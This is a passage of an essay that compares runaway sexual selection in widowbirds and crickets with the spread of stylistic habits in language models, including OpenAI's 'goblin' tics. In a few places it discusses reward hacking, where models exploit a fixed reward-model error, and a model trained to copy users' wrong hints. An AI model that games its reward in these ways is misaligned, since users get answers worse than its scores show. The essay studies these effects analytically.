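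It is much harder to establish the order with people. The taste for lists is the best candidate for a preference that predates chatbots, because people showed it when the researchers varied the formatting and tried to hold the rest constant. Lists, headings and citations are also far older than chatbots. But Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited people who had passed a qualifying test for AI-related tasks and had probably read a good deal of chatbot text. None of these studies included readers who had seen almost no chatbot text, the comparison that would settle the matter.

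The length coefficient on Chatbot Arena stayed steady between August 2024 and April 2025, which mildly supports the hypothesis. If chatbots were teaching people to like long answers, we might expect that taste to have grown. However, eight months is a short time, and the mix of voters and models also changed.

Another reason length is the doubtful case is that some of its appeal is probably deserved. A longer answer can contain an extra step, a caveat or an example that the reader needed. Voters also sometimes reject the longer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) assembled a test from 1,000 Arena contests in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and at least as heavily formatted. When Bharadwaj and colleagues artificially exaggerated five features, the average correlation with human approval was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. These averages cover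 all five features, so they can't settle the question for length, but they suggest that people are less easily impressed by empty display than the reward models trained to imitate them.

The prediction that separately trained models should converge on the same habits fits the evidence less well. In 2024, style control raised the rankings of Anthropic's Claude models and lowered those of the small models from OpenAI and xAI, so the companies' models differed noticeably in style even though they faced the same voters. The companies may have trained for approval to different degrees, or some may have disliked the long, bulleted style and trained against it. Shared tastes could still be pushing all of them toward the same style, but developers can evidently resist that pressure.

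## Widowbird tails and cricket songs: can taste and display drive each other?

Under the sensory bias hypothesis, a display evolves to suit a taste that stays roughly the same, whereas in Ronald Fisher's runaway process the taste evolves too. Fisher first proposed this in 1915, when many biologists still doubted that females chose mates by their ornaments. Arguably the first experimental evidence from the wild that they do came almost seventy years later, from the long-tailed widowbird, a small African bird.

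### Cutting and gluing tails

A breeding male long-tailed widowbird weighs about 40 grams and is black with red shoulders and a tail about half a metre long. Females are brown, streaky and short-tailed, and several may nest in one male's patch of grassland. Andersson (1982), in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, tested whether the tail itself helps males win mates. Andersson had first considered studying peacocks, but the display grounds he found in Sri Lanka were in jungle with many elephants and wild buffalo, according to Sridhar (2017) in *Revisiting Andersson 1982*.

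Andersson went to the Kenyan highlands instead. He mapped the territories of 36 males, counted the nests in each, and sorted the males into nine groups of four with similar tails and territories. Each male in a group got a different treatment, chosen at random:

- Andersson cut one male's tail to about 14 cm.
- He glued the cut feathers to a second male's tail, which made it 20 to 30 cm longer.
- He cut a third male's tail and glued the same feathers back on.
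- He left the fourth male's tail alone.

Andersson included the third male in case the cutting and gluing affected a bird's success regardless of the tail's final length. Bharadwaj and colleagues took a similar precaution with chatbot answers by comparing two rewritten versions instead of a rewrite and an original.

Andersson searched each territory for nests once a week until the end of the season, walking in parallel lines about two metres apart. He compared each male's new count with his earlier one so that differences between territories would not distort the result. Stanford University's *Sexual Selection* reports that the males had not differed significantly in mating success before the treatment. Afterwards, the nine males with lengthened tails gained more new nests than either control group, and the nine with shortened tails gained the fewest.

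Because males were assigned longer tails at random, the tails must have caused the extra nests. Males with shortened tails kept their territories as long as the others and courted as actively, so neither losing to rivals nor courting less can explain the difference. The males that attracted the most nests had tails longer than any found in nature, so female choice was still favouring longer tails when the experiment began.

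Andersson told Sridhar that the experiment can't explain why females prefer long tails. The preference could be a sensory bias, since a spread tail makes a male look two to three times as large from the side and so easier to see across open grass, although females also spend a long time comparing males before they mate. Another possibility is that long-tailed males are healthier. The experiment also predates DNA tests of paternity, so Andersson had to assume that each male fathered the young in his territory. When Sridhar interviewed him in 2016, nobody had studied mate choice in this species again.

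We also can't tell from the experiment what any one female prefers. Roff and Fairbairn (2014), in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, make this point about Jackson's widowbird, a related species whose longer-tailed males also do better. Every female might prefer the longest tail she can find, or each might prefer a particular length, with enough females preferring very long tails to produce the same overall pattern. The difference matters for Fisher's argument because a preference for a particular length stops selecting for longer tails once males reach that length.

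### Fisher's argument

Suppose some females prefer long tails, and both tail length and the preference are partly inherited. A female with this preference mates with a long-tailed male. Their sons tend to have long tails and their daughters tend to prefer them, but each of the young carries genes for both traits, including the one it doesn't show. After many such matings, genes for the preference and genes for long tails occur together more often than they would by chance.

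Now long-tailed males have more offspring, and those offspring are more likely than others to carry genes for the taste. The taste therefore spreads even if choosing a long-tailed mate doesn't help a female survive or have more young. A stronger taste then gives long-tailed males a bigger advantage, which spreads the taste further.

Fisher thought the process might well begin with a useful preference. If males with slightly longer tails were at first also healthier, females would gain by choosing them, and the preference could then persist after the longer tail had stopped being useful. He expected tails to lengthen at a rate proportional to the growth already achieved, and so exponentially, until the higher death rate of long-tailed males cancelled out their extra matings.

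Mate choice has to keep renewing the association between the two sets of genes, because reproduction shuffles genes. If females began to mate at random, the association between genes on different chromosomes would halve each generation.

### Lande's line

In 1981 the biologist Russell Lande turned Fisher's verbal argument into a mathematical model. *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* (Mead and Arnold, 2004) describes it and the 20 or so models that followed. Lande assumed that many genes influence the display and many influence the taste, that every female finds a mate, that choosing doesn't reduce her survival or fertility, and that males don't help raise the young.

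In a simple version, the push that selection gives the display is

push = b × taste − c × (display − survival optimum),

where b is the strength of mate choice, c is the strength of survival selection, and the survival optimum is the tail length that would be best if females didn't care. A taste of zero means that females have no preference, and higher values mean a stronger preference for long tails. In each generation,

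change in display = ½ × G × push

change in taste = ½ × B × push.

G is the display's genetic variance, which measures how much males differ in display for genetic reasons. B is the genetic covariance between display and taste, which measures how strongly the two sets of genes go together. The factors of one half appear because selection acts only on males. Nothing selects the taste directly, so the taste never changes if B is zero.

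Evolution stops when the push is zero, and this happens wherever

display = survival optimum + (b/c) × taste.

That is a line, not a point. A population can come to rest with a weak taste and short tails or with a strong taste and long ones. Long tails cost more males their lives, but anywhere on the line the extra matings exactly offset those losses, so selection no longer changes the tails. Whether it comes to rest at all depends on how the push changes. Combining the equations above, the push changes in each generation by

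½ × push × (b × B − c × G).

If the bracket is negative, the push fades and the population settles on the line. When B/G is greater than c/b, the bracket is positive, so the push grows and the population runs away from the line at increasing speed.

In this example, b = 0.2, c = 0.1 and G = 1, so the threshold is 0.5. The display starts at its survival optimum, counted as zero, and the taste starts at 1. The table shows the display, with the taste in brackets, for three values of B/G.

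| Generation | B/G = 0 | B/G = 0.3 | B/G = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
| 35 | 1.7 (1) | 2.5 (1.8) | 5.0 (4.5) |
| 70 | 1.9 (1) | 3.8 (2.1) | 15.0 (11.5) |
| 105 | 2.0 (1) | 4.4 (2.3) | 35.0 (25.5) |
| Eventually | 2 (1) | 5 (2.5) | No limit |

With a ratio of 0.3, the push shrinks by 2% per generation. With 0.7, it grows by 2% per generation and doubles every 35 generations. The first column shows what we would expect from a fixed sensory bias. In the second column, the display ends up two and a half times as exaggerated as in the first without a runaway, so a very long tail is not evidence of one. Mead and Arnold suggest that settling may be the usual outcome in nature because it requires less extreme genetic values.

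Early critics questioned the assumption that females lose nothing by choosing. If a female loses time or young by searching for a mate, selection acts directly on the taste. The line can then shrink to a single point, sometimes one with no taste and no exaggerated display. This result led biologists to lose interest in the models for a while. In later versions, runaway could still occur when females lost something by choosing, and display and taste could also grow and shrink in endless cycles.

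### How many males does a female see?

Females in Lande's model could survey every male in the population, but in the 20 species for which Roff and Fairbairn found figures, females examined only 4.5 males on average before choosing. Peahens examined three. The fewer males a female can compare, the more her choice of mate depends on luck, and the weaker the genetic association between taste and display becomes.

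To see how much this matters, Roff and Fairbairn simulated populations of 10,000 animals for 10,000 generations, with 100 genes for the taste and another 100 for the display. They let females examine at most 5, 20 or 100 males. They also compared absolute taste, where a female has a fixed ideal such as a 60 cm tail, with relative taste, where she wants a tail some amount longer than the average she sees.

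| Taste | Survival selection on the display | Most males examined | Runaway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Negligible or strong | 5, 20 or 100 | Never |
| Relative | Negligible | 5, 20 or 100 | Always |
| Relative | Strong | 5 | Never |
| Relative | Strong | 20 or 100 | Always |

The second row follows from Lande's condition. With no survival selection, c is zero, so the threshold is also zero and any positive association is enough. The last row was surprising because Lande's model had predicted runaway in only a few of those cases. In these runs, the displays became so extreme that fewer than 1% of males survived, and the researchers stopped the runs. They attribute this to the model, because real females would find it increasingly hard to locate a suitable male, and the burden of searching would eventually stop the process.

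In those doomed populations, the display moved by an average of 6.6 standard deviations and the taste by only 0.5. If a female prefers a tail slightly longer than average, the length she prefers rises with the average even though her relative taste stays the same.

The genetic correlation between taste and display, which can range from −1 to 1, was below 0.2 in most of the simulations. With relative tastes and no survival selection it never rose above 0.02, yet all those populations ran away. A weak correlation therefore doesn't rule out runaway when survival selection is absent, but it is a much bigger obstacle when survival selection opposes the display. If taste and display have equal genetic variance, a correlation of 0.2 makes B/G equal to 0.2, and runaway then requires mate choice to be more than five times as strong as survival selection. Roff and Fairbairn conclude that taste and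 display will usually evolve together slowly, if at all. They expect this to be most likely in species whose males gather to display, where a female can compare many at once.

### Looking for the correlation in animals

*The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection* (Greenfield, Alem and colleagues, 2014) combined the published measurements and found a significant positive genetic correlation between taste and display in fewer than 20% of the species. The overall average was only slightly above zero. No thorough study that covered several subgroups of a species had found a significant positive correlation. Greenfield and colleagues suggested that the correlation might come and go, or that something like Fisher's process might sometimes work without it.

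Sharma, Wilson and Hosken (2016), in *Fisher's sons' effect in sexual selection*, replied that most of the studies were almost certainly too small to detect the correlation. This is plausible. For example, one study of collared flycatchers that Roff and Fairbairn list put the correlation at 0.02 with a standard error of 0.17. With an error that large, an estimate must reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so a study would usually miss a true correlation of 0.1. But the reply doesn't show that the correlation exists, so there is still little direct evidence for or against Fisher's process.

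*The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix* (Roff, 2025) gives a more favourable count from a different survey, in which 63% of 43 studies detected some association between taste and display. The associations were still weak, between about 0.05 and 0.2, which is the range Roff and Fairbairn had expected from the simulations.

### The crickets that did not call longer

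Roff also tested whether female choice could change a display. He bred sand crickets, whose males attract females by chirping, from 73 females caught around Jacksonville, Florida. In each test, a female sat in one of three buckets joined by tubes, and the other two buckets each held a male that she could hear but not see. From the third generation onwards, motion detectors counted her trips to each male. In two "selected" lines, Roff mated each female with the male she had visited more often. In two "random" lines, he gave each female a male at random. He continued for 11 generations and measured 14 features of the males' songs.

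Females' strongest preference was for males that spent more time calling, and in every generation from the third on, the chosen males called significantly more than the rejected ones. Roff therefore expected calling time to increase in the selected lines, but it didn't. Six other features, including volume, did change differently in the selected and random lines, as expected if female choice was affecting them.

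Roff's explanation is that the same genes influence several features of the song. When females choose males that call for longer, they favour genes for long calling, but they also choose males for other features, and some of the genes for those features shorten calling. In his simulation of eight generations, direct selection added 0.18 standard deviations to calling time and selection on other features took away 0.11. The small net increase would be hard to detect, and calling time fell in 31% of the simulated experiments.

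Volume, by contrast, rose in the simulation even though females showed no preference for loudness itself once Roff took the other features into account. Loudness and calling time share many genes, and selection on other features accounted for 0.43 of the 0.49 standard deviations by which volume rose.

Even the preference for long calling was less a matter of taste than it seemed, because a female cricket doesn't approach a silent male, and 89% of the time in these tests only one male was calling. When Roff looked only at pairs of males that had called for nearly equal times, he found that females paid most attention to the structure of the song, especially the rate of chirping.

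The results on taste are mixed. After 11 generations, females from the random lines had weaker preferences for calling time, volume and chirp rate, which suggests that mate choice had helped to maintain the taste. Random mating should halve the genetic correlation between song and taste each generation, so the correlation should nearly have vanished in these lines, but it showed no sign of doing so. Roff infers that some genes affect both song and taste, in which case random mating can't separate the two effects. However, his estimates are very imprecise, and only two of the 14 correlations differed significantly from zero.

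None of this disproves runaway, because eleven generations is a short time for a process that takes 35 to double its speed in the worked example above. But the experiment shows that a strong and persistent preference may fail to change the display it favours, and may change something else instead.

### Prum's null model

The ornithologist Richard Prum treats Fisher's process as the default explanation, even though the evidence for it is thin. As Davis and Arnocky explain, Prum takes the models of Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick, in which no natural selection acts on the taste, as the null model of mate choice. A null model is what researchers assume until the evidence requires something more. On this view, anyone who believes that an ornament shows its bearer's health has to demonstrate it, and the fact that females like the ornament doesn't count as evidence.

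One argument for Prum's view is that the null model assumes so little. Wherever taste and display are both heritable and females choose by the display, some genetic association should follow, whether or not the display has any other meaning. Prum's view also fits the variety of ornaments among related species. A population can drift along Lande's line, so two isolated populations may evolve different displays for no practical reason, whereas a reliable sign of health should have little reason to change once it has evolved.

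The null model covers populations that settle as well as those in which the display runs away. That makes it more plausible, but also harder to test. Hardly any study has measured all the quantities it depends on. Finding a genetic correlation wouldn't confirm the model, because the same correlation can arise when the display is a sign of good genes or of a helpful mate. And if choosing usually lowers females' fitness, the model's starting assumption is false for most species.

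Mead and Arnold object to treating Fisher's process and good genes as rivals, as textbooks often do. Choosing for good genes also links taste and display, so Fisher's process would run alongside. The useful question is how much good genes add. They cite an argument that good genes probably add little, because the benefit has to pass from taste to display and then from display to overall fitness, and either link may be weak. That argument supports Prum, but they regard the matter as unsettled.

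Prum's rule about the burden of proof seems right, whether or not his account of how most ornaments evolved is correct. Raters' preference for a certain style of answer is not, by itself, evidence that the style goes with better content. Failing to find such a link also doesn't show that the style spread by a runaway process.

### What a runaway in text would require

Language models and their raters don't reproduce together, so Fisher's genetic association has no direct counterpart in training. But a runaway may not need that association. Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021), in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, built a model in which males judge a rival by the size of some signal, such as a horn, and adjust their aggression to it. Female choice plays no part in the model. The signal can still run away, because as signals grow, every male faces rivals with bigger signals, and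 this strengthens selection for bigger signals. Moore and colleagues conclude that all runaways of this kind need a source of selection that itself evolves.

The same reasoning predicts that exaggeration in rated text can speed itself up only if the chooser's taste gets stronger as the text changes. A reward model trained once and then left alone has a fixed taste, like the first column of the worked example, and the KL penalty limits exaggeration roughly as survival selection does. A language model trained against it may pick up a ridiculous habit, but the habit should level off. If the language model's scores keep rising while its answers get worse, it is exploiting a fixed error in the reward model, which is a different problem from a runaway.

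People could behave differently, because a rater who compares two answers may well have a relative taste. If raters always pick the slightly warmer answer, and developers keep collecting comparisons between the newest models' answers, warmth can increase round after round while the raters' taste stays the same. That growth would be steady. It would accelerate only if raters who had got used to warm answers wanted a bigger difference than before, or if AI judges learned a stronger preference for warmth from the text they judge. We can't tell from a habit's growth alone whether tastes follow models in this way.

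The most direct test would be to ask new groups of ordinary users each year to judge the same pairs of answers, one plain and one exaggerated. In a runaway, the preference for the exaggerated versions should grow as chatbots adopt the style. If the preference stays level while the style spreads, taste isn't changing. Researchers could also borrow Andersson's method and include answers more exaggerated than any current model writes. Raters with a fixed ideal should reject these answers, while raters who still prefer them would be favouring more of the display than yet exists, as the widowbirds did.

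Lande's line also suggests comparing companies. If raters share older tastes, separately trained models should develop the same habits. If each company's raters and models instead shape one another in isolation, the models' habits should drift apart for no practical reason, as ornaments may in separated populations. The differences in style between companies' models in 2024 would fit this second account, but deliberate decisions by the developers would explain them just as well.

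## Goblins in OpenAI's models: how a useless habit spread

If a habit becomes more common with each new version of a language model, the cause may be a runaway, but it may also be steady selection or plain copying. The best-documented case is from OpenAI, whose models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors in late 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward that the company used in training.

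### From one personality to the rest

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, when staff were checking the new GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked them to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. At the time this didn't seem especially alarming.

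GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI found that the creatures were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

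The instructions explain part of this, since they call for whimsy. OpenAI checked whether training had added to it by comparing answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

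OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as goblins became more common in Nerdy answers, they also became more common in answers written without the instructions, by nearly the same proportion, though from a much lower base. The same parameters produce a model's answers in every setting, so a reward given in one setting can change its answers in others.

Developers often use a model's own answers as worked examples for further training, so some answers that mentioned goblins also went back into training. When OpenAI searched the examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) similarly defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the text needs to communicate. A high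 count is therefore not enough to show a tic, since an answer about pond life may need to mention frogs.

An answer that developers reuse as a training example comes closer to having offspring than one that only receives a score, but reuse does not by itself make a habit grow. If 1% of a model's answers mention goblins and developers pick examples at random, about 1% of the examples will mention them, and a model that imitates those examples should mention goblins about as often as before. The share rises only if the examples mention goblins more often than the model's ordinary answers do. That could happen because a reward favoured the goblin answers, or because answers written for the Nerdy personality became examples for every setting. OpenAI's account leaves both possibilities open.

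OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet goblins appeared in its output more often than in GPT-5.4's. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

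Some evidence comes from outside the company. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a statement from Arena, the voting site. Arena had plotted how often successive GPT models used creature words, and noted that it doesn't instruct the models to avoid them. The post also describes about an hour of failed attempts to get a goblin out of the models in simple one-question chats, which doesn't rule out an increase, since a word can become 175% more common and still be rare.

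### Did anyone like the goblins?

OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures". It does not say what produced those rewards. They might have come from a reward model trained on people's ratings, or from a language model that graded answers against a description of the personality. The account does not show that human raters liked goblins.

Some observers guessed that human raters liked the goblins. In a comment collected in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that a couple of raters "must have been really into it" and that some quirk of training had exaggerated their enthusiasm. That is possible, but training on a machine's grades can also produce a useless habit that no human liked. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes models that learned to write stories by training on their own judgments. They began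 inserting stray non-English tokens, which readers are unlikely to have wanted. In one story, a string of symbols appears where the name of a reporter's employer should be.

Researchers have looked directly for a human preference for certain words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama model, only one of which had been trained on human preferences, and had each version write the rest. The version trained on human preferences used "underscore" about 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the other version, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with 0.6. The two versions also differed in other training, so this comparison alone can't show that raters caused the difference.

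Juzek and Ward therefore recruited people from countries in Africa and Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Each person chose between pairs of abstracts that matched in content and length, one of which had many more of the words that the trained version overused. They chose that abstract in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons, which is a difference of just under 0.1 units in the formula for reward models. With a β of 0.1, even this small difference would lead the ideal solution to RLHF to make the favoured abstract about 2.6 times as likely, relative to its rival, as it was before training.

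The result needs some caution, partly because the researchers excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. They also picked the abstracts from a large set that the model had written, rather than swapping single words, so the two abstracts in a pair may have differed in other ways. And "nuanced", the word that increased most, may have put people off. In pairs where the wordier abstract contained it, people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. Still, the study measured what people chose, and nobody has published such a measurement for goblins.

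### Rewarded, or along for the ride?

A grader may score an answer higher because it contains a goblin, in which case training rewards goblins directly. But if the grader scores the answer highly for its wit, and witty answers tend to contain goblins, the goblins are hitchhiking. Soubki and colleagues use the term for any trait that training makes more or less common without the reward explicitly targeting it. They compare such traits to those of the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected the foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

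Their other example, the long-tailed widowbird, doesn't fit. They describe the long tail as accompanying a male's success without causing it, and argue that artificially lengthening it would not bring him more surviving descendants. Andersson did not count these, but his experiment showed that females were choosing the tail itself. In the terms used for text, the tail was rewarded, unlike the foxes' ears.

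The paper's clearest demonstration of hitchhiking is a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer has a hidden quality that determines its chance of a reward, and some answers also have a trait that doesn't affect the reward. Training spread the trait when Soubki and colleagues made it more common among good answers, and reduced it when they made it more common among bad ones.

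They then trained a real, very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, such as (36 + 22) × 6 with four options. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Except in one set of runs, each question came with a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B." The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run.

To measure how much each model relied on hints, the researchers asked it 512 new questions, each twice with a different wrong hint. They scored how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it. A score of 0 means changing the hint made no difference, and 1 means the model copied every hint. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. Models trained on hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or trained without hints, ended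 up with scores near 0.

The dividing line makes sense because a guess among four options is right 25% of the time. A model that is bad at arithmetic can therefore double its score by copying a hint that is right half the time. Copying a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than guessing, and copying a worse one lowers its score. This also makes the case less like floppy ears than it first appears. Following wrong hints never earned a reward, but the model learned the general habit of following hints because, unlike mentioning goblins, it helped the model get sums right and so earned rewards on average.

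In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a somewhat larger model on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Features that were more active in correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those more active in wrong answers became weaker. Most of this hitchhiking happened within the first three to five of 20 training steps, although selection for correct answers continued and accuracy kept improving.

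The Price equation fitted these changes closely. In the hint experiment, its estimate of the total change, averaged over three runs, was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. In the experiment on internal features, predicted and observed changes correlated at 0.98. But for a trait that stays fixed as the model changes, the equation is true by definition, so the close fit shows that the researchers sampled enough answers to estimate the equation's terms. The fit would have been just as close if the reward had targeted the trait directly.

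OpenAI's account supports reading the goblins either as a rewarded trait or as a hitchhiker on one. Its summary mentions high rewards for creature metaphors, which would make goblins a rewarded trait. Its description of the feedback loop starts with a reward for playful style and adds that some of the rewarded answers contained the tic, which is hitchhiking. The audit can't show which is right, because answers with goblins are probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI could test this by adding or removing a goblin in finished answers, changing as little else as possible, and scoring both versions with the Nerdy reward.

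I suspect the reward did favour the creatures themselves to some extent. A grader scoring answers for nerdy playfulness could easily give higher scores to those that mentioned goblins, much as the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested gave higher scores to answers with jargon. Even then, the goblins might count as hitchhikers under Soubki and colleagues' definition, because nobody had explicitly targeted them. That is a weakness of the definition when the reward comes from a learned model, because its developers may not know what it rewards.

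Outside the Nerdy personality, the goblins were along for the ride on either reading, since OpenAI did not apply the reward there at all.

### A toy model of feedback

OpenAI calls what happened a feedback loop, but a feedback loop is a runaway process only if the taste changes along with the text. The following toy model shows how large that change would have to be. The model is original to this report, and nobody has fitted it to data.

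Suppose a starting model's answers vary in some trait, such as playfulness, and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with variance v. Suppose also that each extra unit of the trait adds y to the reward, so y measures the strength of the taste. Training with a KL penalty ideally multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β). Applied to a normal distribution, this leaves the variance as it was and moves the average by

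shift = v × y / β.

A fixed taste produces a fixed amount of exaggeration. With v = 1, y = 0.1 and β = 0.1, for example, the average moves by one unit. The result has the same form as Lande's equilibrium line for animals, with the starting model's average in place of the survival optimum and v/β in place of the ratio of mate choice to survival selection.

Companies train new versions repeatedly, however. If they start from the same model each time and the taste has not changed, they get the same shift each time. If they start from the latest version and measure the KL penalty from there, every round adds another equal step, so the penalty limits how far the text can move in one round but not in total.

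Now let the taste follow the text. Suppose developers return to the same starting model each time, but the chooser has become used to the last version's answers, and every unit by which those had shifted adds k to the strength of the taste. Then

new shift = a + g × last shift,

where a is the first round's shift and g = k × v / β. If g is below 1, the shift settles at a/(1 − g). If g is 1 or more, it grows without limit. The table gives the total shift from the original model, in multiples of a.

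| Round | Same start, fixed taste | Start from last version, fixed taste | Same start, taste follows (g = 0.6) | Same start, taste follows (g = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 26.0 |
| Eventually | 1 | No limit | 2.5 | No limit |

After three rounds, a runaway with g = 1.2 has moved the text only slightly further than a fixed taste with repeated restarts, so the two would be easy to confuse at that stage. A weaker KL penalty also makes a runaway more likely, even if people react as before, because halving β doubles g. The risk is highest when each round starts from the latest version and the taste follows the total shift. Each round then multiplies the existing shift by 1 + g and adds a, so any positive g produces accelerating growth.

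Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the reward keeps rising however playful the text becomes, though most raters would presumably object to too many goblins. It also keeps the variance constant. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on those of its own outputs that people picked. The average reward climbs towards its maximum, while the variance of the reward shrinks to zero. Since g is proportional to variance, such a loop should weaken as the answers become more alike.

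Goblins became more common over several versions of OpenAI's models. Repeated selection with a fixed preference would produce that increase without a runaway, and OpenAI had also put answers containing goblins back into its training examples. OpenAI reports no evidence that the Nerdy reward, or whoever supplied the ratings behind it, came to favour creatures more strongly as they appeared more often, which we would need to call the increase a runaway.

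### Do tastes follow the text?

Goblins aside, a runaway in text is possible only if k is above zero for some chooser, and machine judges are the obvious candidates. Developers usually make a reward model by adapting an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that the reward model keeps some of the original's leanings. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured different values from those built on Google's Gemma. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of the data. If a company builds each new reward model from its newest language model, the language model's habits could become preferences in the next round of training. However, the study looked at values and did not test whether verbal habits carry over too.

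AI judges also tend to prefer AI-written text. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues took human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had language models write alternatives. Five language models then chose between the human and machine versions. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's descriptions.

| Subject | AI judges | Human judges |
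|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, so the size of the gap is uncertain. There was no gap for films described by the older GPT-3.5. But the gap for products is so large that a bigger human sample would probably not remove it.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the same choices and found no sign that models particularly favour their own writing. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from how attractive each model's text was to all the judges and how much each judge favoured machine text in general. That difference is within the range of chance. The data could have missed an extra preference of less than about four points, but it would be small compared with the taste the models share. A style that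 one company's AI judge favours is therefore likely to be favoured by another's, which would push separately trained models towards the same habits.

Both analyses compare judges at a single moment, so neither shows a taste changing over time. A preference for machine text could have been there from the start. Estimating k would require giving the same pairs of answers to successive generations of judges.

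Most of the evidence of change over time in people concerns how they speak. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation. To estimate how common the words most characteristic of ChatGPT would have become without it, they tracked other words that had followed similar trends before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than estimated. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common.

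Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. When they had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's on 63% of trials. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The forced choice comes close to measuring taste, but it was made within a single session and concerned words for objects. The experiment didn't test whether people would also rate an answer higher if it used the chatbot's word.

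People's judgements can drift too. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people arrays of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labelled 65% of arrays "more sad". New participants, who saw the classifier's answer after giving their own, answered "more sad" 50% of the time before the interaction and 61% by the end. When people took the classifier's place, the bias did not grow.

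The classifier exaggerated the bias because its training data were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3% tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the 3%, but when they used random labels with the same tilt, it labelled every array sad. Raters of chatbot answers also often disagree, which may be one reason reward models can turn a slight preference into a strong one. But the face task has a right answer, and people may follow a machine there because they think it is more accurate than they are. They have less reason to defer to a machine about whether they like goblins in an answer.

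Standards for judging text also seem to be changing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI-written text is already affecting the criteria applied to scientific papers about AI. Judging papers is closer to what a rater does than speaking is. But people's tastes may not have changed, because the criteria would also shift if reviewers let models write their reviews.

The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then declined. In the six months to April 2026, it was 15% below the estimated baseline in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a general sample. The use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid "delve" once the media had identified it as a mark of AI writing, while OpenAI's newer models also stopped using it so often.

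In the toy model, this kind of reaction makes g negative. With g = −0.5, the shift goes from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.75, and settles at two-thirds of what a fixed taste would produce. OpenAI's staff seem to have reacted to the goblins in this way, finding them funny at first and then reporting them in growing numbers. But dislike restrains a habit only once that dislike affects training, and by the time OpenAI had traced the goblins to their source, GPT-5.5 was already learning from text full of them.

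## The peacock's train and the cover letter: when a display is honest

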